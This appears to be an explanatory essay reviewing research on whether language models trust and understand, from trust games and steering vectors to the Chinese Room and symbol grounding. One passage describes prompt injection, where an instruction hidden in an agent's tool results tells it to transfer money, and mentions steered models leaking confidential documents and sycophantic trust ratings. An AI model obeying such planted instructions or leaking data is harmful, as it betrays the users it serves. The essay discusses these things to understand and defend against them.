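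*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of models playing this game. The researchers told GPT-4 and several weaker models to play as one of 53 invented people, each with a name, a job and a background. The model wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before it named a sum. Xie and colleagues counted the result as trust if the sum was positive and within the $10 limit, and if the written reasoning explained the amount. Most of the models met both conditions. One GPT-4 character expressed a strong belief in human goodness and sent all $10, while another, an analyst who knew nothing about the other player, sent $5.

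But a player might send money out of generosity rather than trust, so the experimenters also used a dictator game, which is identical except that the trustee can't return anything. They also offered the player two equally risky gambles, one that depended on another person's choice and one that depended on chance.

| | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent in the trust game | $6.90 | $6.00 |
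| Average sent when nothing can come back | $6.30 | $3.60 |
| Took a risk that depended on another player | 72% | 54% |
| Took the same risk when it depended on chance | 21% | 29% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. Both sent more when they could get something back, but people sent $2.40 more and GPT-4 only 60 cents more. GPT-4 would have given away about nine-tenths of the money anyway, which looks more like generosity with imaginary dollars than like trust.

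Their evidence on risk is stronger. In another version, a trustor who declines to trust gets a safe $10. If she trusts, she gets $15 when the other player cooperates and $8 when he doesn't. If he cooperates with probability p, trusting pays 15p + 8(1 − p) on average, which is more than $10 when p is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. GPT-4's characters trusted more often as p rose, and their curve was closer to the human one than any other model's. Smaller models such as Vicuna-13b often didn't respond to the change in risk.

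Xie and colleagues wanted to know whether models could stand in for human subjects in social science, and resemblance to human choices is the right test for that purpose. It is weaker evidence that a model trusts anyone, because a model that has learned from human writing how trusting people behave could produce these choices when asked to play a character, and the experimenters had assigned the models characters.

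In *A closer look at how large language models 'trust' humans* (2026), Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover studied decisions about people instead of games. Their scenarios included whether to accept a loan request, and they varied the applicant's competence, benevolence, integrity and demographic details. The overall pattern resembled the way people come to trust each other, but models differed in how they formed that trust. In some cases, neither the applicant's trustworthiness nor the demographic details predicted the decision well. Hebrew University's announcement of the research, *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People*, describes the models' judgments as more rigid and less nuanced than human ones and warns that their biases may be harder to detect. Xie and colleagues had found a gender bias in the trust game, where GPT-4 sent 55 cents more than its usual average to players it was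 told were women and 21 cents less to men.

### Do the measures agree?

If a model had a settled attitude of trust toward a partner, its ratings and its choices should tend to rise and fall together. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tested this with pairs of agents that ran on the same model: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3. They tried to build trust through three turns of friendly chat, through a prewritten conversation, or through instructions that described an existing relationship such as a long collaboration. Then they measured the result in three ways:

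- The model answered 18 questions from a scale for partners in close relationships, such as "Do I behave in a consistent manner?"
- It played 36 investment games similar to the trust game, with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000.
- Its partner tried to talk it out of its answers to 434 contentious questions and 1,225 comparisons of politicians. The partner used the same arguments whether or not any trust-building had come first.

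In experiments by Buyl and colleagues, friendly chat made GPT-4o and Gemini report much more trust in their partner but hardly changed DeepSeek's ratings. It barely changed how much GPT-4o invested, and at higher stakes DeepSeek invested less after trust-building than without it. Yet every trust-building method made the models easier to persuade. Combining chat with an instruction to be trusting was the most effective method for persuasion but the least effective for investment. Across all the variants tested, correlations between the different kinds of measure ranged from low to strongly negative.

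These correlations compare ways of building trust, so they don't show that a model with high ratings is a poor investor. Researchers also disagree about how closely the corresponding measures match in people. Even so, the result undermines any inference from what a model reports to what it will do. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the high ratings come mainly from sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The persuasion results also may not reflect trust, because a model that gives way to a friendly partner may just be pliable.

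*Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* (Plebe, 2026) reports a similar gap in nineteen models. They all scored high on trust in a questionnaire adapted from human research, but they differed widely in simulated situations. GPT-4o-mini's choices about whether to delegate varied with signs of the other party's competence, while Llama-2-7B delegated at a steady rate regardless.

### Relying on a partner to the right degree

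A model can respond to evidence about its partner and still rely on it too much or too little. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which the right amount of reliance has an exact answer. In each, a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a test, help the partner or take over. The scenario states the probabilities and the costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the total expected cost of every option:

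expected cost of an action = expected cost now + expected cost of the best decisions afterward

The second term includes the value of information. An action that has a worse immediate result can be the best choice if it reveals which partner is reliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the seven models, making all three decisions correctly in 96.9 percent of the scenarios. Qwen3.8 27B did so in 56.5 percent. A scenario about contracts shows a common mistake. The cheapest choice is to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeds and to switch to one that rewards performance after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they bought too much protection in both cases.

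They also bought too many tests. In 32 scenarios no test was worth its price, but Sonnet bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. In one case a test cost 0.30 units and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average, and every model except Sol paid for it. Across all the models, more than half of the needless tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the next decision.

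Sonnet was much worse at learning from ordinary work than from explicit audits. In one scenario, a model can reserve the routes proposed by two advisers or rely on one adviser alone. Reserving both has a slightly lower immediate cost (1.837 against 1.860), but the model then learns only that at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, and lowers the total expected cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios with this structure, Sonnet chose the lower immediate cost 14 times. It bought the same kind of information in all seven matched cases that offered it as an explicit audit.

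Better estimates of the partner's reliability didn't fix the problem. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Outside a benchmark, agents aren't given a table of probabilities and costs, so these scores may overstate how well the models would do in practice.

### Changing the model from inside

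The experiments so far record only the models' inputs and outputs. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) examines activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. Simple classifiers used the activations of three small models to predict whether human readers had found a consumer's story trustworthy, with 62 to 67 percent accuracy at best. So the activations contain some information about trustworthiness, but this doesn't show that the information affects what the models rely on.

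To test for use, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether behavior changes. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) began with 2,000 conversations in which a user makes a claim that the assistant can't verify, such as having a qualification or having completed a step. Each conversation came with two helpful replies, only one of which relied on the claim. The researchers used 1,800 of these pairs to learn a vector for each layer of the network, then added the vectors to the activations without changing the weights. At a layer with activation h and vector v, the altered activation is h + αv. A positive α should make the model rely more on the user's claims, and a negative α less.

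It did so in all six models they tried. They then applied the same vectors to agents at work, on both users' messages and tool results. One test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads. For example, an agent looks up a customer's bank transactions to total her spending and finds a message among them telling it to send money to an account. Such attacks normally succeeded against Qwen3.5-27B 33.6 percent of the time, but only 7.1 percent at α = −2. At half that strength, the average score on four tests of general ability stayed within 2.7 points of normal, so the models hadn't simply become less capable.

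This is the best evidence that something inside a model influences reliance in general, because the vectors came from everyday conversations with users and still changed how agents treated tool results. It is less clear that this something should be called "trust". Raising α made models more likely to leak confidential documents when an outsider asked for them, but no more likely to commit blackmail, which nobody had asked for. A general readiness to do what others ask would explain this about as well as trust would. Lasnier and colleagues checked the most obvious alternatives, refusal and sycophancy, and found that their vectors were nearly unrelated to the known directions for both, though they accept that the vectors may capture other things, such as doubt. They also learned separate vectors for the user's message and the assistant's reply. The two sets had similar effects but pointed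 in quite different directions, which counts against a single internal "trust" setting.

### Vulnerability with nothing to lose

Lasnier and colleagues use Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. They argue that an assistant accepts vulnerability when it acts on a claim it can't verify, because its response will be worse if the claim is false. They make no claim about subjective experience. But a bad response isn't obviously a loss to the model. The players in the trust game couldn't spend their $10, and if the coding agent destroys the customers' names, the shop suffers the loss.

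One reply is that a trustor needs only a goal that can fail. Debnath and colleagues draw on a theory by Castelfranchi and Falcone in which trust involves a trustor, a trustee, an action and a goal of the trustor's that the action serves. The agent has a goal at least in Dennett's sense, because we can predict much of what it does by treating it as trying to split the column without losing data. A false claim about a backup could make it fail at that goal. People also sometimes trust others with property that isn't their own. A club treasurer who lends out the club's savings may lose none of her own money if the borrower disappears.

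The treasurer, however, presumably cares about the club, or at least will have to face its members. Mayer and colleagues require the trustee's action to be important to the trustor, and no experiment described here shows that anything is important to a model. Models' responses to higher stakes don't show this either. In the games run by Buyl and colleagues, before any trust-building, Gemini's average score for investing fell from 58 percent with $10 budgets to 33 percent with $100,000 budgets. The larger number in its context made Gemini more cautious, although the model had no more to lose.

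"Conditional reliance" is a safer description than "trust". It means that the model acts on what others tell it, to a degree that depends on signs of how reliable they are. This description fits most of the results but is too generous for some, since Llama-2-7B's reliance hardly depended on those signs. It leaves out only the finding that a single intervention changes reliance on both users and tools, which can be added without supposing that the model expects goodwill or could feel betrayed. The evidence supports the word "trust" only in a much thinner sense, such as Nguyen's, where trust is unquestioning reliance. An agent that deletes a column because of an old comment might qualify on that account, although a person who trusts in this way deflects questions that the agent may never have raised.

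### The backup, the comment and the other agent

Whatever the right word is, the agent still has to decide how much weight to give each claim, and the developer can influence this.

Her statement that she has taken a backup is much like the claims in Lasnier and colleagues' conversations. An agent that relies on it will run the script that drops the column, but the agent could still do the job without relying on it, by copying the table first or by renaming the old column and leaving it in place for a week. Taking one of these precautions is better even if she is completely honest, because she may have backed up the wrong database and the precaution takes little work. If she says instead that customers with only one name should have it stored as a given name, the agent should follow her instruction, because how the shop wants its data is her decision.

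The comment that the column is unused is weak evidence because it may be out of date. Chu and Huang's calculations suggest that the agent should ask whether a check could change its decision. A second search for `full_name` almost certainly couldn't change it, because a text search misses the nightly report, but renaming the column in a test database and running the report could. The agent should also treat text in files as evidence about the code and never as orders, because an attacker's instruction can reach it through a comment as easily as through a list of bank transactions.

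The other agent's message that its tests pass is better evidence with the test output attached. A few turns of friendly chat made models easier to persuade even when the arguments stayed the same, so agents that work together should probably exchange logs and lists of changed files instead of having long conversations. Merging one agent's changes at a time is a little slower, but it also helps because if a test then fails, everyone knows whose work to check, as with the two route advisers.

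Lasnier and colleagues suggest setting trust separately for each source, high for a verified user and low for web content. Their method needs access to a model's activations, which a developer who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. She can write the policy into the agent's instructions instead, but this may not work. When Xie and colleagues told models "you must not trust the other player", most sent less money, but only a few models followed both that instruction and its opposite. To test how far the agent trusts the comments, she could plant a false one in a copy of the project and see whether the agent checks it before deleting anything. She would learn little by asking the agent, because models' ratings match their choices poorly.

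## What would it take for a model to understand?

Much of the case against trusting models depends on a claim about understanding. Pritchard thinks a model can't be a trustworthy informant because it doesn't understand its own output, and Al argues that a trusted party must grasp that someone depends on it. Assessing these claims requires knowing what understanding would take, and answers to that question differ widely.

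In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) start from the form of the claim rather than choosing among these answers. The claim is always that some system S understands some target T. To be precise, a speaker has to specify S, T and the relation she means between them.

"It understands our code" is vague, because the developer might mean that the agent understands the database language SQL, the shop's schema, how data reaches the nightly report, or the customers' names. An agent can be excellent at SQL and still handle names badly. If its script splits `full_name` at the last space, it records María García López's family name as López, although by Spanish custom she has two family names, García and López. The script runs without errors, and every test may pass.

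Most philosophers agree that understanding something involves seeing how its parts are connected, but they agree on little else. For James Woodward, seeing those connections means being able to answer "what if things had been different?" questions, such as what would happen to the nightly report if the column had another name.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past observations and returns the entry for the time in question. EQUATION has no table and calculates the distance from a physical law:

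d = 0.5 × g × t²

Here d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a fall of two seconds, the formula gives 19.6 metres. Real objects fall a little less far because of air resistance, which the formula leaves out. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 percent.

Two scientists could accept all of this and still disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks doing well on the test is at least part of understanding, so she chooses LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks the score is only indirect evidence of understanding. He chooses EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances come about.

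On Dr Decode's *model-based* account, understanding depends on what is inside a system, such as a representation whose structure matches the target. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time (an object that falls for twice as long falls four times as far), while LOOK-UP has only a list of paired times and distances.

Dr Benchmark holds an *ability-based* account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. Such an account doesn't have to favor LOOK-UP, because people who use benchmarks usually care about some wider ability. If someone asks about a fall of 2.37 seconds and the table has no such entry, EQUATION can answer and LOOK-UP can't. So an ability-based account that counts performance on new cases leads to the same verdict as the model-based one.

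Chen and colleagues add two requirements that someone might attach to either account. One is the right causal history. If an image classifier labels a picture "class 949", we can't tell what it has understood unless we know that the training pictures in that class were of strawberries. Similarly, we might say that a therapy chatbot understands a patient called Alex after talking with her for months. It has never met Alex B., who is so similar to Alex that conversations with her would have left the chatbot in exactly the same state. Anyone who thinks the chatbot understands Alex but not Alex B. is treating causal history as part of what understanding requires.

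This can matter for code too. Many web shops start from the same public template, which a model may have seen often in training. The model's picture of the developer's code could then be accurate without coming from her code, and it would stay the same after she changed the code.

The other possible requirement is conscious experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't experienced it. Experience seems relevant to understanding love or grief, but it is hard to see why understanding a database column would require it. Chen and colleagues suggest that even for love, experience may only be the way to acquire the right internal model, and not part of the understanding.

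| What understanding requires | Which program understands falling objects better? |
|---|---|
| A high score on this test | LOOK-UP |
| The ability to handle new cases | EQUATION |
| Internal structure that matches the target | EQUATION |
| One of the above, plus the right causal history | It depends on where the table and the formula came from. If the table holds real measurements, LOOK-UP may understand something narrow, such as how those objects fell in those conditions |
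| One of the above, plus conscious experience | Presumably neither, though the example doesn't settle it |

Both main accounts are hard to apply. Supporters of a model-based account have to say which internal properties count, and what to make of properties that don't affect behavior. We would hesitate to say that a man understands the law of gravity if he keeps misapplying it, even if a scan showed the law somewhere in his brain. Supporters of an ability-based account have to decide how far to generalize from a finite set of successes. EQUATION is accurate for a fall in a vacuum, which may show that it understands falling objects or only that it understands falling objects in a vacuum. Scores also become poor evidence once developers optimize a system for them.

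Another limit, which Wu (2026) points out in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, is that a system with a good internal model of one area may be unable to build a model of a new one. Suppose two route planners have the same correct map of six places and the same search procedure. They give identical answers to every question about connections and shortest routes, including routes nobody has asked about before. Both then receive reports covering all fifteen possible connections between six places in a new area. One planner draws a new map, but the other can only keep using the old one. No test on the old area could have revealed this difference. Similarly, an agent that represents the shop's database correctly might be unable to work out an unfamiliar one, so the developer has to test that separately.

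### Which system does the understanding?

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone might specify the system. A coding agent has a place at each of them.

| Level | In the developer's case | A claim about it |
|---|---|---|
| Base system | The network architecture and the training method in general | "Language models can't understand code" |
| Trained system | One particular model with its weights fixed | "This model understands SQL" |
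| Embedded system | That model with tools to search files, query the database and run tests | "The agent understands how the report gets its data" |
| Distributed system | The agent and the developer, taken as a unit | "Between us, we understand this database" |

People often argue for a claim at one level with evidence from another. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a common case, the redescription fallacy, which is to reason that because developers first train language models to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all the trained models do. The training objective shaped the network, but it doesn't fully describe what the network ended up doing. Similarly, EQUATION's only task is to predict distances, and that doesn't tell us whether it uses a table or a law.

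The difference between the trained model and the agent matters most for the developer. If she removes the agent's access to the files, it may still understand SQL as well as before, but it can no longer find out how the nightly report works. At the distributed level, she may remember that the accountant needs the report's columns in a fixed order, while the agent has read every file that feeds the report. Neither alone could predict what the change will do. The pair loses its understanding while she is on holiday, even though the agent hasn't changed.

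van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give an example of a capacity that appears only at a higher level. Models failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, after which they played reasonably well. Yet when the textbook surveys the evidence on understanding language, it lists plenty for models on their own and none for agents studied in interaction. So when a developer says that her agent understands something, much of the research she could cite is about a different system.

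### The Chinese Room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment is the best-known argument that no program understands anything just by running. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions. He follows the rules and sends back fluent answers, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concludes that handling symbols according to rules isn't enough for understanding. He thinks the same holds for a computer, since it does nothing else when it runs a program.

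The most common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, comparable to the chip that executes a program. Nobody claims that the chip understands Chinese. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rule book and notes. In Chen and colleagues' terms, Searle has picked the wrong S. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still couldn't say what a single character meant. A defender of the systems reply can say that two systems now share one head, and that only one of them answers when we ask the man in English.

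Whether the argument works depends on what understanding requires. It fails on a purely ability-based account, because the room answers the questions well. On a model-based account, the result depends on what the rule book contains, which the story doesn't specify. If the book is just a list of replies, the room resembles LOOK-UP. If following the rules builds and revises a detailed record of the situation the questions describe, the room is more like EQUATION.

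I suspect the story persuades people because they imagine being the man and notice that nothing would make sense to them.

Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that a Chinese speaker has a different experience from the man in the room, and that this may be part of why we credit only the speaker with understanding. On this reading, the argument assumes that understanding requires conscious experience. Searle himself framed the argument in terms of symbols and their meanings, which suggests a different requirement, a link between the symbols and the things they stand for.

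If understanding requires consciousness, the developer has no good grounds for her remark about the agent. But knowing this wouldn't help her predict whether the nightly report will break.

### Block's complete table

Ned Block's 1981 example more closely matches the worry that models only repeat what they have stored. He imagined a machine that has a huge database of all possible exchanges, looks up whatever the user types, and returns the matching reply. It could hold an intelligent conversation just by looking things up, and so pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

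This argument depends on a model-based requirement, since the machine's only defect is internal. Block's machine is harder for ability-based accounts to handle than LOOK-UP was. LOOK-UP fails on times that aren't in its table, but Block's table is complete by definition and even includes good answers to every "what if" question, so no new case could expose the machine. Anyone who thinks understanding is purely an ability has to either accept that this machine understands or concede that it matters how a system produces its answers.

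Nobody could build Block's machine, however, because a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different strings of twenty words, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Language models do memorize some passages, but Millière and Buckner cite research indicating that their capacity to memorize is limited and that they produce text that isn't in their training data. So Block's example may refute a theory of understanding without showing anything about language models.

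A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on cases that resemble their training examples and become unreliable as cases differ more from them. If that is right, the developer should expect good work on splitting names, which thousands of public projects do, and worse work on a report that builds its queries in a way only her shop uses. This is an empirical claim, so no thought experiment can settle it.

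### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese will go from symbols to more symbols and never reach the things they refer to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this comparison in 1990 to explain what he called the symbol grounding problem. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the same reasoning to language models. They argue that meaning connects language to something outside it, and that a model trained only on text has access only to the form of language, so it can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

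They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but fails when the other islander faces a bear and asks for help defending herself, because it has never had access to the things the words are about.

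The argument depends on causal history: the octopus lacks the right connection to bears. Critics have replied in several ways.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, question how direct the connection has to be. Cats cause people to write about them, and that writing shapes the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both. They have no firm view on what the octopus can represent. But they point out that scientists use the patterns produced by things too small to see to form hypotheses about those things, and a clever enough octopus might do the same with its messages.

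Other critics say that a model can get its connection to the world from people. We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community that has used his name since he was alive. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of the community. But on Saul Kripke's original theory, a speaker must *intend* to use a name as the people she learned it from did. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, and that their outputs therefore have no meaning, although readers can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

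A speaker can also use meaningful words without understanding them. Goldstein and Levinstein mention someone who reads French sentences aloud phonetically without knowing any French. The sentences may well mean something, but the reader doesn't understand them. So even if borrowed reference gives a model's words meaning, it doesn't show that the model understands them.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, rather than from reference. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without any clear object to point to, and text contains plenty of evidence about how such concepts are related. Millière and Buckner object that the statistical patterns a model learns may only imitate those relations. If meaning depends on all of a concept's relations, any change in one part of the network of concepts could also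 change the meaning of everything else.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give the most detailed reply, which Millière and Buckner summarize. It focuses on the vectors inside the model instead of the words the model produces. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, an internal state represents something in the world if it meets two conditions. First, it must carry information about that thing. A model's state can do this indirectly, because the world shaped the people who wrote the training text. Second, it must have the *function* of carrying that information, and it gets this function from a history of selection. For example, a state in a frog's brain has the function of detecting flies because detecting flies helped frogs survive, so when a bee triggers that state, it misrepresents the bee as a fly.

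Training a model to predict the next token doesn't obviously give its internal states a function that concerns the world, since a plausible continuation may be false. But developers later train models on human ratings, which reward factual accuracy, among other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training can select internal states because they help the model get the world right. If so, a model doesn't need a camera or a body for grounding, and having one wouldn't be enough. On this view, causal history matters, and some models have the right one. The argument seems particularly promising for models trained on whether their code ran, but it would have to be shown to hold for each kind of content, and rewarding a model for passing tests can also reward incorrect code.

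Unlike the octopus, which could only listen and send messages, a coding agent can delete a file and then find that the file won't open. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the premise of the octopus argument, because the agent gets feedback from the world on its use of words like "file" and "delete". They add that the feedback mostly arrives as more text in the context.

How much this helps depends on the target. Chen and colleagues note that when the target is part of a virtual environment, the system needs contact with the virtual thing, not with anything outside the computer. A database column is a virtual thing, and an agent that queries it has about as direct contact with it as the developer does. The customers, however, are outside the computer. The agent is connected to María García López through a row of text, and it knows about Spanish names from what other people have written.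 The form-and-meaning argument is therefore much weaker against the claim that the agent understands the schema than against the claim that it understands the people whose names it is moving.

### Literal belief, quasi-belief and caution

Coding agents often name new things. An agent might write a function, call it `split_legacy_name`, and refer to it correctly for the rest of the session. It can't have borrowed the reference from its training text, because the function didn't exist when that text was written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that such cases are easiest to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model. For interpretationists, who think that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behavior well, this is direct evidence that the model has them. Lederman and Mahowald conclude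 that anyone who thinks there is some chance interpretationism is true should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further. They defend the view that ChatGPT is literally a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from the everyday observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that anything that understands a question knows what the words mean, that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, they argue, and actions involve intentions, which involve goals. On their argument, anyone who accepts that ChatGPT understands the question is committed to its having a whole mind, though they leave consciousness out of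 the discussion.

They are good at exposing bad arguments on the other side. Calling a model "just autocomplete" is like calling a hundred-dollar bill just dyed linen and cotton, which describes the material correctly but doesn't make the bill worthless. Strange mistakes don't show that a model has no mind, either. Nobody doubts that children have beliefs, even though they make things up and walk away in the middle of conversations.

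But a sceptic can accept every link and reason in the opposite direction. If the model has no beliefs, it has no knowledge, and so it didn't understand the question. The argument therefore depends on the opening observation that the model did understand it. Cappelen and Dever reply that we recognize other people's minds by simple observation too, without examining neurons or settling on a theory. That is true, but Block's machine would also seem to understand the question about France, so anyone who denies that it does must think that observing the answers isn't always enough. And something with a mind can still be bad at databases, so even if Cappelen and Dever are right, the developer learns little about her migration.

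Goldstein and Levinstein instead start from existing theories of belief. They think there is strong evidence that models have internal representations of the world. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether models' dispositions are stable enough. Coding agents are one of their main cases. An agent that breaks a task into parts, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its plan when they fail seems to have beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and intentions. The case against is that its goals come from the user's prompt, it typically starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behavior is a patchwork of influences from training and instructions.

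They consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behavior, which makes it hard to see the model as one agent with one set of goals. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different outputs, in which case a model that contradicts itself may be saying things it doesn't believe. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes more confidently that nearly all the theories of belief and desire it covers would allow language agents to have both.

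Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the models we interact with are at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms let us talk about a model's beliefs without first settling whether they are real. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that a quasi-belief is exactly what an interpretationist would call a belief. But Chalmers only stipulates how he will use the new word and doesn't offer a theory of belief. The developer can say that her agent quasi-believes that nothing reads the column, and a critic who thinks software can't believe anything has no reason to object. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but it leaves open whether the beliefs are real, a question Dennett thought didn't matter. Quasi-belief therefore can't settle questions that depend on real belief, such as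 whether the agent's message about the tests is sincere.

Chalmers also proposes that S, the quasi-agent, is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which employees at work remember nothing of their lives outside. On this view, the quasi-agent that quasi-believes it should copy the names before deleting the column exists only in this afternoon's session. A new session with the same model and tools would have a different quasi-agent.

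Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, is more concerned with how such words affect the people who use them. He warns that as models get better at imitating human language, people more easily see them as more human than they are, and that words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make this worse. He recommends that people repeatedly remind themselves how the systems work. Someone could follow this advice about language while believing that models have minds. It is useful when someone says "the agent knows that the tests pass", which may mean only that the model wrote the kind of sentence that usually ends a report on finished work.

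### Is the question idle?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. Everyone knows how submarines move through water, so the only open question is whether to call it swimming. Some people feel the same about whether models understand. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the philosophical dispute is partly about words, and Goldstein and Levinstein mention that models may differ so much from familiar minds that there is no definite fact about how our concepts apply to them. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Because there is so little agreement on what "understand" means, the survey is weak evidence about the models themselves.

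The comparison with submarines fits some of these disputes better than others. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on everything that LOOK-UP and EQUATION do, and if they never had to use either program again, it would matter little who was right. But someone who has to predict a fall of 2.37 seconds needs to know which program has a table in it. Choices about words can also have practical consequences. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One looks at its internal representations, one at its performance, one at its history and one at its experience. If the system is a psychiatrist that can prescribe drugs, regulators may allow or forbid it depending on which scientist's standard they adopt.

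The question becomes useful to the developer once she makes it more specific than her original remark. She and her colleague could argue about "It understands our code" while agreeing on everything the agent will do. She could instead say that this agent, with file search and a test database, can find the code that will break when `full_name` is removed, including code that doesn't spell out the column's name. Her colleague could then show she is wrong by pointing to the nightly report.

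## Do test results and internal mechanisms show that models understand?

Suppose the developer stops using the word "understand" and asks only whether the agent's changes to the nightly report will work. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann make what they call the reintroduction argument, that she will soon need the concept again, whatever she calls it.

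In their example, a doctor is given an unusual diagnosis by an AI model. She could describe the model as a mathematical function from text to probabilities, but that description would be correct even if the diagnosis were absurd, so it can't help her decide whether to believe the diagnosis. She could say that the model matches patterns, but some patterns follow the causes of a disease and others only follow the way doctors write. If she trusts a model when it tracks causes and distrusts it when it only imitates medical prose, she is drawing the distinction that people usually call understanding versus parroting.

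One could reply that the developer only needs the model's track record. If it was right in 95 percent of similar cases, she can rely on it without deciding what it understands. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) criticizes benchmarks but grants that a model that scores 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95 percent on another sample of the same kind. That may be enough for much of the developer's work, such as replacing `full_name` in code that spells the name out.

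Queloz and Beckmann answer that it is difficult to tell which past cases are similar. The doctor consulted the model because the case was unusual. Which past cases resemble it depends on the cause of the symptoms, which she is trying to find out.

The developer is better placed than the doctor because she knows how unusual the nightly report is. She can see that the agent's successes on ordinary code are weak evidence of how it will handle the report. But to predict how it will do, she would also have to know why it succeeded before, for example whether it searched for the column's name or followed the data through the code.

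It is less clear that this has to be a question about *understanding*. A mercury thermometer with a perfect record in a kitchen will fail in a Siberian winter, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. Someone who asks about this wants to know how the thermometer works, and nobody would say she is asking what it understands. Queloz and Beckmann would point out that people ask whether a model responds to causes, copes with new cases and gives answers that fit together, and that these same questions appear in philosophical accounts of understanding. The argument shows that people facing a new case need to ask about the process behind an output. It leaves fairly open whether to use the word "understanding", and someone who doubts that the word applies can still use the evidence about the process.

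### Features, connections and circuits

Researchers picture the vector that a model's layers adjust as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space seem to represent particular things, and researchers call each of these directions a *feature*.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment by Adly Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. One feature in the model responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF" and in pictures. When the experimenters set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the model uses the feature when it produces an answer.

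A *connection* is a learned link through which one feature makes another more or less active. For example, a link from Michael Jordan to basketball helps a model complete the sentence "Michael Jordan plays". A *circuit* is a group of components, usually spread over several layers, that together carry out a procedure.

One of the first clear circuits turned up by accident. Researchers were training a small network on sums that start over after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, and it seemed only to have memorized its examples. One of them left it running during a vacation and came back to find that it could solve sums it had never seen. The network had begun like LOOK-UP and become something like EQUATION. Other researchers later worked out that it represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles, so its sums started over automatically after a full turn.

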